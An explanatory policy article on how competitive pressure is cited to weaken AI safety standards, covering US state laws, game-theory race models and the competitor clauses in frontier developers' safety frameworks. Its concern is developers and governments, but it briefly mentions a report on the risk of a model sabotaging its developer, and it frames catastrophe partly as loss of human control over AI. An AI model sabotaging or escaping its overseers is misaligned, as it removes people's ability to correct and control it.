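# How fear of falling behind is used to justify lower AI safety standards, even where regulation exists

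## What does it mean to lower a safety standard because a rival might get ahead?

A safety standard is the level of protection that a law or a company's own policy requires before anyone may train, use or release a powerful AI system. The competitive threat argument is the claim that a company or government should weaken, delay or waive such a standard because a rival not bound by it would get ahead. Executives, senators and cabinet members have all made this argument, mostly about frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. The standards in question concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or of a lasting loss of human control over AI.

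OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, provided an example in April 2025 when it revised its rules on dangerous AI abilities. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", under conditions that limit the change. Safeguards are measures that reduce risk, such as filters against misuse, security against theft of the model, and monitoring.

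These requirements belong to a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Most frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and under the framework OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently" minimize that risk. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development.

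### The argument, step by step

Spelled out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. A rival is close enough to overtake.
2. The safety requirement costs speed.
3. The rival will not bear the same cost.
4. The rival's winning would be worse than the risk that a lower standard adds.
5. So the company or government should relax the requirement.

Deciding whether to lower a safety standard involves questions of fact, even if some of the answers are forecasts: how close the rival is, how much the rule delays development, and whether the rival faces a similar rule. Weighing the rival's victory against the added risk is a value judgement, but it also depends on estimates of how likely a catastrophe would be under the lower standard and what the rival would do with a lead. Two people could agree on every estimate and still disagree about lowering the standard, because one of them fears a hostile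 government's dominance more than a small chance of mass death.

People who argue for lowering a safety standard usually don't say outright that they are weighing the risk of moving too slowly against the risk of less safe AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes an order on military AI in which Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, made the comparison explicit. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want of it.

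The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that relaxing this particular rule would change who wins. If the rival would overtake anyway, or would never catch up, the lower standard adds risk without any benefit. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) identifies three such hidden assumptions in the version of the argument that governments use: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that the rules slow developers enough to matter in the race, and that getting there first adds more security than hurried, lightly governed deployment takes away. Abiri, a law professor, argues that all three are false. Whether or not Abiri is right, Abiri's list is useful because it compares security gained with security lost, so evidence can inform much of what would otherwise be a value judgement.

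OpenAI's sentence reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, examines the safety frameworks of companies that compare themselves with rivals. None of the frameworks gives competitive disadvantage as a reason for lowering safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argue instead that once a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, keeping their own stricter ones no longer makes the world much safer. Williams and colleagues suspect that fear of falling behind also plays a part, since safeguards take money and time. The futility argument depends on what a rival has already released, not on who wins. Evidence that rivals are far behind would therefore weaken the competitive argument without necessarily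 weakening the futility argument.

### Enough safety, and enough compared with whom

The safety standard that a company or legislature adopts may be higher or lower than the sufficient level, which is the protection that would keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. In some industries, regulators state the target as a probability, which makes the gap visible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

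Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which serve as a proxy for risk but don't specify how much risk is tolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether they had shown that their thresholds and safeguards keep the remaining risk within tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, and six of the twelve scored 10% or less. So when a company lowers its standard, outsiders can seldom tell whether its protections are still sufficient or were already insufficient before the change.

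Companies increasingly sidestep the problem by measuring marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to a baseline, the situation chosen for comparison. Absolute risk is the total risk that exists or that a system poses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society can tolerate a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe from all AI combined. A rival releases a model that carries a 1% chance by itself. Your company's model would add 0.05 percentage points with full safeguards and 0.15 with weaker ones, so relaxing the safeguards raises the total from about 1.05% to about 1.15%. Your company can truthfully call this relative increase of less than a tenth small, but only because the existing risk is so high. The extra 0.1 points equals all the risk the society can tolerate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same point with an analogy: 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far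 worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks, so a threshold for added risk should be an absolute quantity.

There are still decent reasons to consider marginal risk. Absolute probabilities of rare disasters are very hard to estimate, and a model that only repeats what any search engine offers does little harm. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this idea to models that anyone can download, with the heaviest testing for those that exceed the best closed models and lighter measures for those well below them. But a model that would have needed heavy testing when it led the field qualifies for a lighter check once the best closed models are well ahead of it, even though its own abilities haven't changed.

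Much therefore depends on which baseline a developer uses. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI systems from one that includes the most dangerous models already on the market, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. OpenAI uses both. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, the company compares the help a model gives with biological or chemical weapons to the help available from 2021 tools, a baseline that no competitor can change. OpenAI's "may adjust" sentence uses the rival's latest release as the baseline.

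European transport regulation also uses relative risk, but it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, as Williams and colleagues explain. A developer that compares its risk with a competitor's may instead be comparing it with the worst current practice.

### How a standard falls while the law stays in force

A regulatory regime includes both binding rules and the bodies that set, interpret and enforce them, and a government can weaken the protection a regime provides without repealing anything. Two American state laws on frontier AI developers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, illustrate most of the ways this can happen. Legislators had various reasons for the changes described below, so the changes show how standards fall but don't by themselves show that the competitive threat argument influenced them.

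The plainest way to lower a safety standard is to weaken a requirement. Under New York's original act, a large developer could not release a frontier model that posed "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and it had to undergo an independent audit every year. The amended act has neither provision, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). City & State New York (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a near copy of California's law, and that legislative leaders got that text strengthened somewhat before the signing.

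Legislators can also raise the threshold at which duties begin. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed in its analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), to cover only developers with annual revenue above $100 million. In the enacted text, reproduced by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the heavier duties start at $500 million. But the final act also became stricter in one respect, lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that defines a catastrophic risk from more than 100 in July to more than 50.

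A delay keeps a requirement but postpones it. The July amendments put off yearly audits until 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow, and the audit requirement was then dropped from the bill before it became law. An exemption removes some cases from a rule. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes information a model gives out if the public can already get it in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", the broad class of AI model that includes chatbots. Under that wording, a developer can't claim the exemption just because a rival's chatbot already gives out the same information.

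Lenient enforcement can lower a safety standard without changing its text. Under the July version of SB 53, only California's attorney general could sue for penalties, so one official's reluctance to sue would have been enough to lower the standard.

The last way is that the law can bind a company to a policy that the company may rewrite. SB 53 requires a large developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, and forbids materially false statements about compliance. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it can legally weaken its framework as long as it discloses the change and complies with the new version. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees updates to the governance framework,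 and material ones go to a board committee. The process does not require a regulator's consent. The company also keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

California considered a firmer rule in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, even if the developer's own policy allowed it. Companies are free to rewrite their policies, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally near danger thresholds, some citing competitors' actions.

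### Who the rival is, and who is making the argument

When a company claims that a rival's victory would be worse, it usually means that it considers itself more careful. Every company can believe this about itself, and if all of them act on it, they create a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if everyone showed restraint, but any company that does so alone loses out. This can lead to a race to the bottom, in which companies repeatedly lower their standards to keep up with each other's cuts. A company may lower its standards even before a rival does. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future systems, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

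Between states, the fear is of foreign domination. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America pauses AI development over safety, Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Senator Ted Cruz has said that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. Abiri sees a narrower version of this in Beijing but concedes that the evidence there is more circumstantial. China's 2023 rules on generative AI kept the draft's content controls but dropped its blanket licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that such leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage.

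Jurisdictions that compete for investment, such as American states or the European Union, stand to lose jobs, tax revenue and data centers. Abiri cites a 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the EU if regulation there proved too strict. In 2025 Anthropic told the White House that American developers might have to relocate overseas, though its complaint was about energy supply, not safety rules. Losing investment matters, but far less than a risk of mass death, and speakers often appeal to a more serious threat. Arbel and Tokson note that industry lobbyists campaigning for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow America down against China.

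People who argue for lowering a safety standard because a rival might get ahead may be sincere or tactical. Someone sincere believes the argument's premises and would want the standard back if they turned out to be false. Someone tactical would oppose the standard anyway. Arbel and Tokson write that a race may put real pressure on AI companies, or serve as a "convenient alibi" for those that neglect safety. The argument has also been used on issues unrelated to AI safety. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg went into a 2018 Senate hearing with notes warning that breaking up the company would strengthen Chinese firms.

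A speaker's motive doesn't determine whether the premises are true, since a lobbyist who cares little for safety may still be right that a rival is three months behind. Motive does matter for what happens afterwards, and conduct gives some clues to it. A sincere speaker has reason to support a rule that also binds the rival, which would remove the disadvantage, and can say in advance when the old standard would return. OpenAI's April 2025 announcement lists conditions for lowering its requirements but none for raising them again.

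## Why does rivalry push even a cautious regulator towards a lower standard?

A regulator can sincerely warn of catastrophe and still set a standard below the sufficient level. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how a race to the bottom can cause this. These models can't predict what a particular government will do, but they show which assumptions lead a regulator to lower its standard and which remove the need to.

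### Capability, safety and enmity

Much of this work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), a short report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 therefore exposes everyone to a 30% risk of disaster.

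In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins as long as nothing goes wrong, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. The model excludes values of e above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success.

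Skimping on safety can add at most one point to a team's score. Skill and resources therefore mostly decide the race when µ is large, but a weak team can overtake a strong one by taking risks when µ is small.

In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a sliver, its chance of winning rises by that sliver divided by µ, and winning instead of watching a rival win is worth its safety level s times e. But with n equal teams, it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance at

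s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. When µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams brings both back to full safety.

The five teams face a collective action problem, since a team that restored its precautions alone would mostly help a less careful team win the race. Economists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one gains by changing only their own.

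In this model, knowing rivals' progress raises the risk of disaster. If every team knows every team's capability, the second-placed team can still win by cutting its safety far enough below the leader's, but it then has to run the riskier AI itself. The leader therefore lowers its own safety until the runner-up no longer finds that risk worth taking. This happens when the leader's safety equals its capability advantage divided by e, so a narrow lead leaves very little safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when no team knows any capability, including its own.

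Adding teams raises the danger in both of these cases. It does not do so when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

Later models qualify the result about information. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a contest between two states, so the better performer usually wins but not always. Public knowledge of capabilities is then riskier than private knowledge only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise it is safer, because states often discover they are far apart and compete less hard. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one.

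*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any moment. In this model, secrecy makes mutual restraint harder, because the longer a firm can hide new abilities before deploying them, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. Companies and governments revise their plans all the time, so this model is probably a better guide to policy than one in which everyone chooses once.

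The finding about the number of competitors has held up better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the same pool of resources is split among more firms, less of it goes to safety and more to speed. In a large enough market, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as able as people at most tasks) even though its expected value to them is negative.

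In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three labs moving from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they take 69 months and the chance is 4%. Gan assumes the 75% figure, taking it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the comparison is informative. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, five times the baseline, lowers the risk only to 54%, because each lab still gains as much as before from speed. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway.

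### Why short races favor the unsafe

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory to study which habits spread when many developers race and copy whoever does well. Each race lasts several rounds. Developers earn a small profit each round, and whoever finishes first gets a far larger prize. Safe developers pay a cost every round and move at normal speed. Unsafe developers skip the cost and move faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned, and in any round they may be found out and lose that round's profit. A third type starts out safe and then copies whatever its opponent did in the previous round.

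In a short race, the prize is much larger than the income developers earn along the way, so finishing first is almost all that matters, and the always-unsafe type takes over unless a setback is very likely. In a long race, the prize is too distant to matter much. Developers depend on the income they earn each round, which they could lose if they are caught being unsafe, so the safe and copying types dominate.

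Han and colleagues find that regulating a short race helps only within a certain range of risk. Suppose two unsafe developers would reach the prize v times as fast as two safe ones, but keep it only if no setback occurs. Both would do better being safe when the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/v, which is about 33% when v = 1.5.

Safe habits spread unaided only when the risk is much higher, above 1 − 1/(3v), or 78%. The 3 is the ratio of an unsafe developer's total winnings to a safe developer's, counting one contest against each type of opponent. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and half of it against an unsafe one, for a total of one and a half prizes. A safe developer wins half a prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one.

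Regulation helps when the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%, because unsafe practices prevail even though everyone would be better off working safely. Above 78%, fear of a setback is enough to keep developers safe. Below 33%, a safety rule holds back developers who on average gain from taking the risk. With more than two competitors, the range in which regulation helps grows and the range in which fear is enough disappears, because one unsafe developer can beat all the careful ones. Some long races call for looser rules in this model, because developers stay safe when faster, riskier work would bring larger gains on average. Members of the team concluded in The Conversation that "AI sprints" need regulation more urgently than "AI marathons".

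That lesson applies poorly to catastrophic risk, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average payoff of the developers in the race. After a setback, the unsafe developer loses its winnings, and in an extension of the model the other developers share the loss, but the calculation leaves out everyone outside the race. A 30% chance of disaster can therefore fall in the range where regulation does harm. If the disaster killed large numbers of people, the threshold for enforcing safety would be far below 33%.

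*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some evidence from people playing such games. Players who lagged behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices, much like the copying type in Han's model. A laboratory game is very different from a government ministry, but the result fits the idea that the side that feels behind is most tempted to cut corners.

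### One regulator and one rival: an illustration

Models that include a regulator often place it outside the race. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), the regulator sets a minimum level of safety, and the companies then choose their best response to it. But a national regulator worried about a foreign rival is itself a competitor. The following example treats it as one, using the payoffs from *Racing to the Precipice* with invented numbers.

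The home regulator picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its country wins the race with chance 1 − ks, where k is the cost of safety in lost lead. With k = 0.9, moving from no safety to full safety cuts the chance of winning from 100% to 10%. The rival's safety level is fixed at r. Whoever wins avoids catastrophe with a probability equal to its own safety level. A safe home win is worth 1, a safe rival win 1 − e, and a catastrophe 0, so the regulator's expected payoff is

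(1 − ks) × s + ks × r × (1 − e)

The first part is the chance of a safe home win, and the second is the chance of a safe rival win times what that is worth to the regulator. Raising s makes a home win safer but also rarer. The best choice is

s = (1 + kr(1 − e)) / (2k)

or full safety if that exceeds 1.

| Cost of safety (k) | Rival's safety (r) | Enmity (e) | Standard chosen (s) | Chance of home win | Chance of catastrophe |
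|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.81 | 28% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.56 | 50% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 50% | 22% |

The regulator in the top row wants only to avoid catastrophe, no matter who wins, yet it still sets a standard below full safety. With full safety, the careless rival would win nine times in ten, and the chance of catastrophe would be 45%. Easing the standard to 0.81 lowers that chance to 42%, the lowest the home regulator can reach by itself. This is the most defensible form of the competitive threat argument, because the lower standard makes everyone slightly safer by reducing how often a less careful rival wins.

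When enmity rises to 1, the standard drops further, to 0.56. This second cut raises the chance of winning from 28% to 50%, but it also raises the chance of catastrophe from 42% to 47%. An official could defend it by saying that a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe, but could not honestly say that it reduces the risk of catastrophe. The two defenses may sound much the same in a speech.

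The amount of ground lost to safety matters as much as how much the regulator dreads losing. With k = 0.5, full safety is best even at maximum enmity. More generally, full safety remains best as long as k is no higher than 1 / (2 − r(1 − e)). Against a rival with r = 0.5, that limit is two-thirds for a regulator with no enmity and one-half for a regulator with maximum enmity. Anyone who wants to lower a standard for fear of losing therefore needs to estimate how much ground the standard loses.

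A strict home standard may not prevent catastrophe. In the case with k = 0.5, the home country takes every precaution, but a 25% chance of catastrophe remains, all of it from the rival. The risk reaches zero only in the fourth row, where the rival is also fully safe and the home regulator doesn't mind losing to it. If the rival is fully safe but enmity is 1, the home regulator's standard falls back to 0.56, which creates a 22% risk by itself. At that level of enmity, r drops out of the formula because the regulator sees no value in a rival's safe success. Better evidence of the rival's caution would therefore not change the regulator's standard.

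### When the rival can choose too

The example assumes the rival's level of safety stays fixed, but a real rival would respond. Whether two cautious governments could then both hold back depends on how they rank the outcomes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the case for racing, which it describes as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma instead. They think each side would rather hold back if it could count on the other to do so, because a disaster caused by losing control of the AI would ruin the winner along with the loser.

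Whether a state should race or pause depends partly on how bad catastrophe is compared with defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each either pause, which is safe, or race, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins. The paper's formulas can be applied to evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little doubt about the technology. Each state then races whatever the other does if the harm from catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, and pauses whatever the other does if the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value. Between these thresholds, a state pauses only if it expects the other to pause.

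On the enmity scale, where catastrophe counts as 0 and a safe win as 1, those thresholds correspond to about 0.39 and 0.10. So a government can be willing to join a mutual pause even if it minds defeat a good deal, but it will pause alone only if it hardly minds losing compared with catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues add that states act on the danger they perceive, and they argue from expert statements, polls and new safety institutes that perceived danger has been rising since 2023.

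Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result by a different argument. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, and at high risk, only restraint is. They write about profit-seeking firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Intermediate risk is the uncomfortable case because two governments with identical interests could either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

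Caution by one side alone can still reduce risk. A second paper by the same economist, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), models a leading country and a follower six months behind, using the same assumed risks as the model of three labs. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for a year and continues safety research, the chance falls to 29%, close to the 27% if both pause. The leader can't pause for much longer, because the follower overtakes it after 12 months.

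Other rules backfire, such as one that makes the leader slow down whenever its monthly risk would exceed a ceiling. This rule lowers the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but with the follower still racing, it raises the global chance of catastrophe to 97%. The ceiling takes effect late, when systems are at their most capable, and gives the follower time to catch up just as its own unrestrained development becomes most dangerous. A government could therefore adopt a rule that looks prudent at home but makes the world less safe, when a blunter rule imposed earlier would have helped.

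### What the models leave out

These results depend on the race having a finish line. Gan's baseline assumes that the first country to complete the most advanced system also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by some defensive intervention. Under that assumption, a two-year pause by both countries lowers the risk to 7%. If the second country's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, the risk with the same pause is 79%. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, observes that existing models largely focus on winner-takes-all races, though advanced AI may instead support several coexisting solutions. The less a country loses by coming second, the lower the enmity and the weaker the case for a concession. Abiri's doubt that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead is directly relevant here.

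The regulators in these models also know far more than real ones. In the two-country example, a standard of 0.8 means a 20% chance of catastrophe if the home country wins, and the regulator can weigh that risk exactly against a better chance of winning. Real officials have capability thresholds and test results, but seldom a probability. They may think they are making the small concession in the table's top row when they are making the larger one in the row below it.

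The model also treats safety as purely a handicap, although competition sometimes rewards patience. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may rush their releases to be first or hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. Customers could also reward caution. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) cites earlier work in which regulation was effective only when users based their trust in developers on how well regulators did their job. If careless developers lost business that way, k would shrink and a strict standard would lead to less lost ground.

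Finally, most of these models treat a country as one rational player. Roussel and colleagues point out that a governing party is also trying to win the next election, which can pull policy away from the country's long-term interest. Ministers also need estimates of k, e and the rival's position, and companies that would bear the cost of a stricter rule hold much of the relevant knowledge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks in public. A regulator could then apply the two-country example correctly and still set the wrong standard, because its estimates came from the companies it regulates.

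## How have AI companies written their competitors into their own safety rules?

A competitor clause is a provision in a safety framework that makes a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's "may adjust" sentence is one example. It was not unusual by October 2025, when Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen organizations referred to rivals' models.

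Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and has issued eight more versions since. The first version let Anthropic loosen its safeguards in response to a rival's conduct only in an emergency. By 2026, competition was the company's main reason for restructuring the whole policy.

### A widening exception

Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more dangerous models. If the company couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before its models needed them, it would pause development and deployment. In a later version, Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

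That commitment had exceptions from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, quotes the 2023 wording, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". An ordinary competitor pulling ahead would not have qualified. The company's example was a "clearly bad actor" building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, at a time when AI could help stop it.

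In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception to cover ordinary competitors. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own. The exception no longer required a malicious rival or an imminent catastrophe. In return, the company promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

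The exception made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, as Williams and Freund point out. But it was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not correct the many people who believed the company had bound itself to pause no matter what its rivals did.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI attached four conditions to its April 2025 clause. Before adjusting its requirements in response to a rival's release, OpenAI would:

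- "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape had actually changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- assess that the adjustment does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 clause because it requires a rival to have released a system, not just be close to building one. The required public acknowledgement also makes it harder to lower a standard quietly. The last condition is weak, since a company can easily be more protective than a rival that has almost no protections. The main limit is therefore the condition that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides what counts as a meaningful increase. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after the framework came out.

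OpenAI has not retired the Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause. When it published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards do much less good unless every developer of equally dangerous models applies them. It presented these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's clause allows the standard to fall only after a rival does something dangerous, while Google DeepMind's wording allows it to fall if rivals simply haven't adopted the safeguard. Anthropic restructured its own policy along similar lines a year later.

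### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the language that implied a pause. The old policy committed the company to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same. The new one separates the steps Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it believes the whole industry should take. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

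Anthropic commits unconditionally to keeping at least its existing ASL-3 protections for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Security strong enough to stop thieves backed by a major state appears only among the industry recommendations.

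Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start with strict future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors didn't match them. It now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, because the weaker standard now stays in place by default, whereas the stricter one used to. Anthropic will often be in that position, since companies keep most of their security measures and unreleased models secret.

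The rewrite also removed a capability threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 kept only a higher threshold, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and the company no longer commits to writing an affirmative case. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

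### When a rival's conduct obliges Anthropic to act

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, contains an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The two strongest apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay its own AI? |
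|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
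| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's commitment for when it is ahead of its rivals is to use that lead as time for safety work. This resembles the leading country's year-long pause in Gan's two-country model and has the same limit, in that the obligation ends when a rival gets close.

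Anthropic's commitment applies only if all the relevant competitors can already make a strong case for safety, and it doesn't apply if even one of them can't. Because of this condition, it can't lower the company to a poor standard. When every competitor is careful, the commitment protects against Anthropic becoming the least careful of them.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to automate AI research, and only one of the rivals can show that its risks are contained. Anthropic has no clear lead, and its competitors are not all careful, so neither obligation to delay applies. It only has to try to copy better safeguards that it can feasibly adopt. Yet the pressure to cut safety is greatest in a close race with a careless competitor, and Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for rewriting the policy.

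Anthropic calls the appendix's commitments "necessarily high-level and limited" and doesn't present them as a solution to that race. It expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It can also pause in other circumstances, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The company made this explicit in April 2026, after readers found version 3.0 unclear.

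Anthropic must also disclose more in its Risk Report when the risk from the whole industry is high and the company relies partly on a marginal-risk argument, which defends its own AI by pointing to the risk that others create anyway. The report must describe what Anthropic knows about competitors' abilities and safeguards and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of going ahead and what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a "major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

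Under the new rules, Anthropic could in principle state publicly that its models pose a significant absolute risk and that it is deploying them anyway. The 2024 footnote also allowed the company to go ahead because of a rival, but the new rules specify in much more detail what it has to disclose.

### Why Anthropic gave up the implied pause

Anthropic's central argument is that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". On this view, less careful companies would still release dangerous models, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and "advance the public benefit". An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

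Anthropic's argument has the same form as the one in the earlier example, where a regulator doesn't mind who wins but still lowers its standard. The argument holds only if the company would lose a lot of ground by pausing and the developers who moved ahead would be less safe. It doesn't require the company to value its own success for its own sake.

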